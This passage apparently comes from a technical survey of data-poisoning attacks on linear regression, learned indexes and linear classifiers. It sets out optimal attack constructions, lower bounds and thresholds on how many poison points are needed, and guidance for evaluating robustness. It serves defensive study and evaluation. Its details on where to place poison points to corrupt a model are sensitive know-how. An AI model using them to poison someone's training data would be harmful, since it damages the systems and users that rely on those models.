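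They therefore used a local search that improves the poison points in batches. An earlier method added each batch to the training set only when its turn came, but their method keeps all the poison points in the training set throughout. On house prices, this change alone raised the mean squared error by 1.7% to 7.8%, so the earlier attacks had stopped short of the optimum. Without an upper bound on the error an attack can cause, nobody can tell how far short the new attacks stop.

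### A regression problem with a computable optimum

A learned index is a database structure that predicts where a key, such as a customer number, sits in a sorted list. Many use linear regression to predict this position, or rank, from the key's value. An attacker who inserts a key raises the rank of every larger key by one, which distorts the relationship the regression must fit. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) computes the best attack for small cases and compares a simpler attack with it.

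A single poison key provably does the most damage right next to a genuine key. As the poison key moves between two genuine neighbours, the error either rises, falls, or falls and then rises, so it is highest at one end. Each end may be a local maximum, but the attacker can check them all.

The usual attack with several poison keys is greedy. At each step it adds the single key that raises the error most. Sato and colleagues give a case where this fails. The genuine keys are 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, and the regression fits their ranks with a mean squared error of 0.13. The greedy attack adds 12 and then 10, which raises the error to 0.56. Adding 37 and 38 instead raises it to 0.60, but the greedy attack misses that pair because neither key is the best first choice. An earlier team had reported that the greedy attack matched an exhaustive search on every data set they tested.

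In an optimal attack, every poison key touches a genuine key, directly or through a chain of other poison keys. With 50 genuine keys and five poison keys between 0 and 1,000, this reduces the number of combinations to check from about six trillion to at most 88 million.

For larger cases, Sato and colleagues compute an upper bound on the attack's error by first letting the attacker insert duplicate keys, then letting it choose the poison keys after seeing the slope of the regression line. Both changes can only help the attacker. In 3,000 small cases, the greedy attack always achieved at least 93.3% of the optimal error, and the upper bound was never more than 9.2% above the optimum. With 1,000 genuine keys, where nobody can compute the optimum, the bound was at most 25% above the greedy attack's error and 3% above it on average.

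Sato and colleagues could therefore show that a simple attack was nearly optimal, which Costa and colleagues couldn't do for most of their data sets. The problem differs from most poisoning problems in having one input and an attacker who wants to raise the same training error that the learner minimises, including the error on the poison keys.

### How many poison points a target model requires

Limits on poisoning can also take the form of a minimum number of poison points. Suya and colleagues derive such a minimum for attacks that aim at a target model. If training returns the target $\theta_{tar}$, then no other model $\theta$ can have a lower total loss on the clean and poison points together. The poison points must therefore make up for the target's higher loss on the clean data. Leaving out the penalty on large weights, this gives

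$$|D_p| \;\ge\; \frac{\mathcal{L}(D_{tr}, \theta_{tar}) - \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}, \theta)}{\max_{(x,y)}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y) - \ell(\theta_{tar}; x, y)\right]} .$$

Any comparison model $\theta$ that fits the clean data better than the target gives a valid lower bound, and the evaluator can keep the highest bound found.

In the one-weight example with $x$ between −10 and 10, let the target be $w = -0.01$, which gives every clean point the wrong sign. Its total clean loss is 102.01, compared with 100 for $w = 0$. A poison point at $x = 10$ has a loss of 1 under $w = 0$ and 0.81 under the target, so each poison point offsets at most 0.19 of the 2.01 difference. The attacker therefore needs at least $2.01/0.19 \approx 10.6$ points, or 11 in practice. Comparing the target with a model very close to it, instead of with $w = 0$, raises the bound to 11.2, or 12 points. Twelve points at $x \approx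 9.28$ produce the target, so 12 is the exact minimum.

On real data, Suya and colleagues compared the minimum with the number of points that their own attack used against a support vector machine.

| Data | Target error | Clean points | Minimum | Points used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 5% | 13,007 | 874 | 1,737 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 10% | 13,007 | 3,850 | 5,458 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 15% | 13,007 | 4,904 | 6,192 |
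| Dogs and fish | 10% | 1,800 | 15 | 32 |
| Dogs and fish | 20% | 1,800 | 45 | 89 |
| Dogs and fish | 30% | 1,800 | 83 | 169 |

The digits need far more poison than the photographs. To reproduce the digit model, which has about 15% error, an attacker needs $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.38, while 0.046 might be enough for the dog and fish model, which has twice that error. However, each minimum applies to one particular model, not every model with the same error. Suya and colleagues came close to a different digit model, also with about 15% error, using 3,206 points, well below the minimum for the first model. They couldn't compute a minimum for logistic regression because they had no reliable way to find the largest loss difference.

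### A threshold on the poisoning fraction

Lu and colleagues have a threshold that works for logistic regression and involves no training. Training stops at the target only if the clean and poison gradients cancel there, and in particular they must cancel along the direction of $\theta_{tar}$. In that direction, a poison point with margin $m$ under the target contributes $-m/(1+e^m)$. This is never below −0.278, the value at a margin of about 1.28. A point with a smaller margin hardly pushes in that direction, and the target already fits a point with a much larger margin too well. The attacker therefore needs

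$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{\langle \theta_{tar},\, g_{clean}\rangle}{0.278},$$

where $g_{clean}$ is the average gradient of the clean points at the target. If the right side is negative, the threshold is zero.

In the logistic example, every clean point has margin $w$ when the intercept is zero. For the target $w = -1$, the numerator is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.731$, and the threshold is about 2.6 poison points per clean point. The threshold falls to 0.19 for $w = -0.1$ and to 0.049 for $w = -0.027$. Ten poison points among 200 clean ones were just enough to produce the last of these models. All three models misclassify every clean point, but the least confident one requires the fewest poison points per clean point.

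These figures assume that poison points can lie anywhere. If features must stay between −10 and 10, a poison point pushes the weight at most about ten times as hard as a clean point when $w$ is near zero, so the attacker cannot produce an inverted classifier with $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. The general threshold still holds under such limits, but it underestimates how much poison the attacker needs.

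Lu and colleagues tested the threshold on 200 points in the plane, using many target models that misclassified every point. Gradient Canceling reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 100% to 0% only once $\varepsilon$ reached the threshold. With more than two classes, the formula gives only a necessary condition, which is also less demanding. For ten classes, the constant rises from 0.278 to about 1.10. The same condition applies to the last layer of a neural network, but the network may be unable to reach the target even when $\varepsilon$ is above the threshold.

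### Data that resist poisoning

Both limits require a target model. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues asked instead why some data sets seem so much harder to poison than others. With 3% poison and no defence, they ran four kinds of attack: gradient ascent, KKT, min-max and one that adds the point on which two models disagree most. The four usually did similar damage on the same data set, but the damage varied greatly between data sets.

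To explain this, they score each example by multiplying its features by the clean model's weights. The separation is the distance between the two classes' average scores, and the spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. The poison range is the distance between the lowest and highest scores a permitted poison point can have. The table shows the strongest attack on a support vector machine, with errors in per cent and increases in percentage points.

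| Data set | Clean error | Increase | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ poison range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (income) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

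Data sets with well-separated classes and a narrow poison range lost the least accuracy. Low clean error did not protect the learner, since removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary reduced clean error to 0.2% but left the attack just as damaging. The income data fit the pattern of separation and poison range only if the ratios leave out people whom the clean model already misclassified.

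Theory supports the pattern in a simple case. Suppose the learner has one feature, each class follows a bell curve, and the weight can only be 1 or −1. Suya and colleagues prove that an optimal attack puts all its poison points at the two ends of the permitted range, each labeled as the opposite of the nearby class. If the range is wide enough, the attack flips the weight's sign, which inverts the classifier. Otherwise it can only shift the decision boundary, which causes few errors if the classes are far apart.

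For general data they prove only an upper bound. With the hinge loss, the error after any attack is at most

$$L(\theta_c) + \varepsilon\,(1 + S),$$

where $L(\theta_c)$ is the clean model's average loss and $S$ is the poison range. If the average scores of the digits 1 and 7 are 2 apart, the ratio in the table gives $S \approx 8.7$, and 3% poison adds about 0.29 to the bound. The strongest attack added 0.024 to the error. With the same separation, the Enron emails have $S \approx 200$, and the bound exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing. The ratios can suggest which data sets are likely to be robust, but they don't prove that the digits are.

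The agreement between the attacks is better evidence for the digits, because three of the four don't climb the validation loss and probably wouldn't stall in the same places. But this evidence covers only linear learners and 3% poison. On the same digits with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, gradient ascent fell more than 12 points short of a better attack.

### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator who tests a learner with a gradient-based attack should report the final loss from every start, not just the best one. Even if ten random starts all end at the same loss, they may have missed a better maximum. If a quarter of starts would reach that maximum, the chance that all ten miss it is about 5%, and the chance is higher if fewer would reach it. The evaluator should also report where the poison points stopped, because points at the edge of the permitted range need a different test from points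 whose hypergradient is zero.

The distance that the weights moved also helps distinguish the two cases. Lu and colleagues found that their earlier two-level attack, TGDA, changed the weights of a digit classifier by 2.45 times their original length but lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. Changing the weights directly by half their length, in a direction chosen to do harm, lowered it by 22.6 points. The learner could therefore be moved, but TGDA had pushed it in a nearly harmless direction.

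An evaluator can expose a failed search by trying a second objective, such as inverted labels, and a second kind of attack, such as one with a target model. If either does clearly more damage with the same number of poison points, the first result was not evidence of robustness. The evaluator should compare the attacks by the learner's 0-1 error on test data, because the attacks' losses aren't on the same scale, and should retrain with several random seeds if the learner isn't convex.

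An evaluation should report loss and error together, along with the number of predictions for each class. Suppose 390 of 1,000 test emails are spam. A filter that lets everything through has an error of 39%, and so does one that misses 195 spam emails and flags 195 legitimate ones. The first filter gives every email the same label, while the second still has some ability to separate the classes. If the loss kept rising while the first filter's predictions stayed the same, the attacker's objective is probably the problem, and inverted labels are worth trying.

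For logistic regression, an evaluator without a global solver can still compare the training loss with the ceiling of $(1+\varepsilon)\log K$. A global solver's best attack may give a lower bound on what the attacker can achieve, and its relaxation may give a tighter upper bound. The evaluator should convert that upper bound into a number of errors before calling the learner robust. Faster certification methods exist for neural networks, but *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* warns that their bounds can be too loose to be informative. Without a useful upper bound, the evaluator can report only that the attacker can do at least the measured damage.
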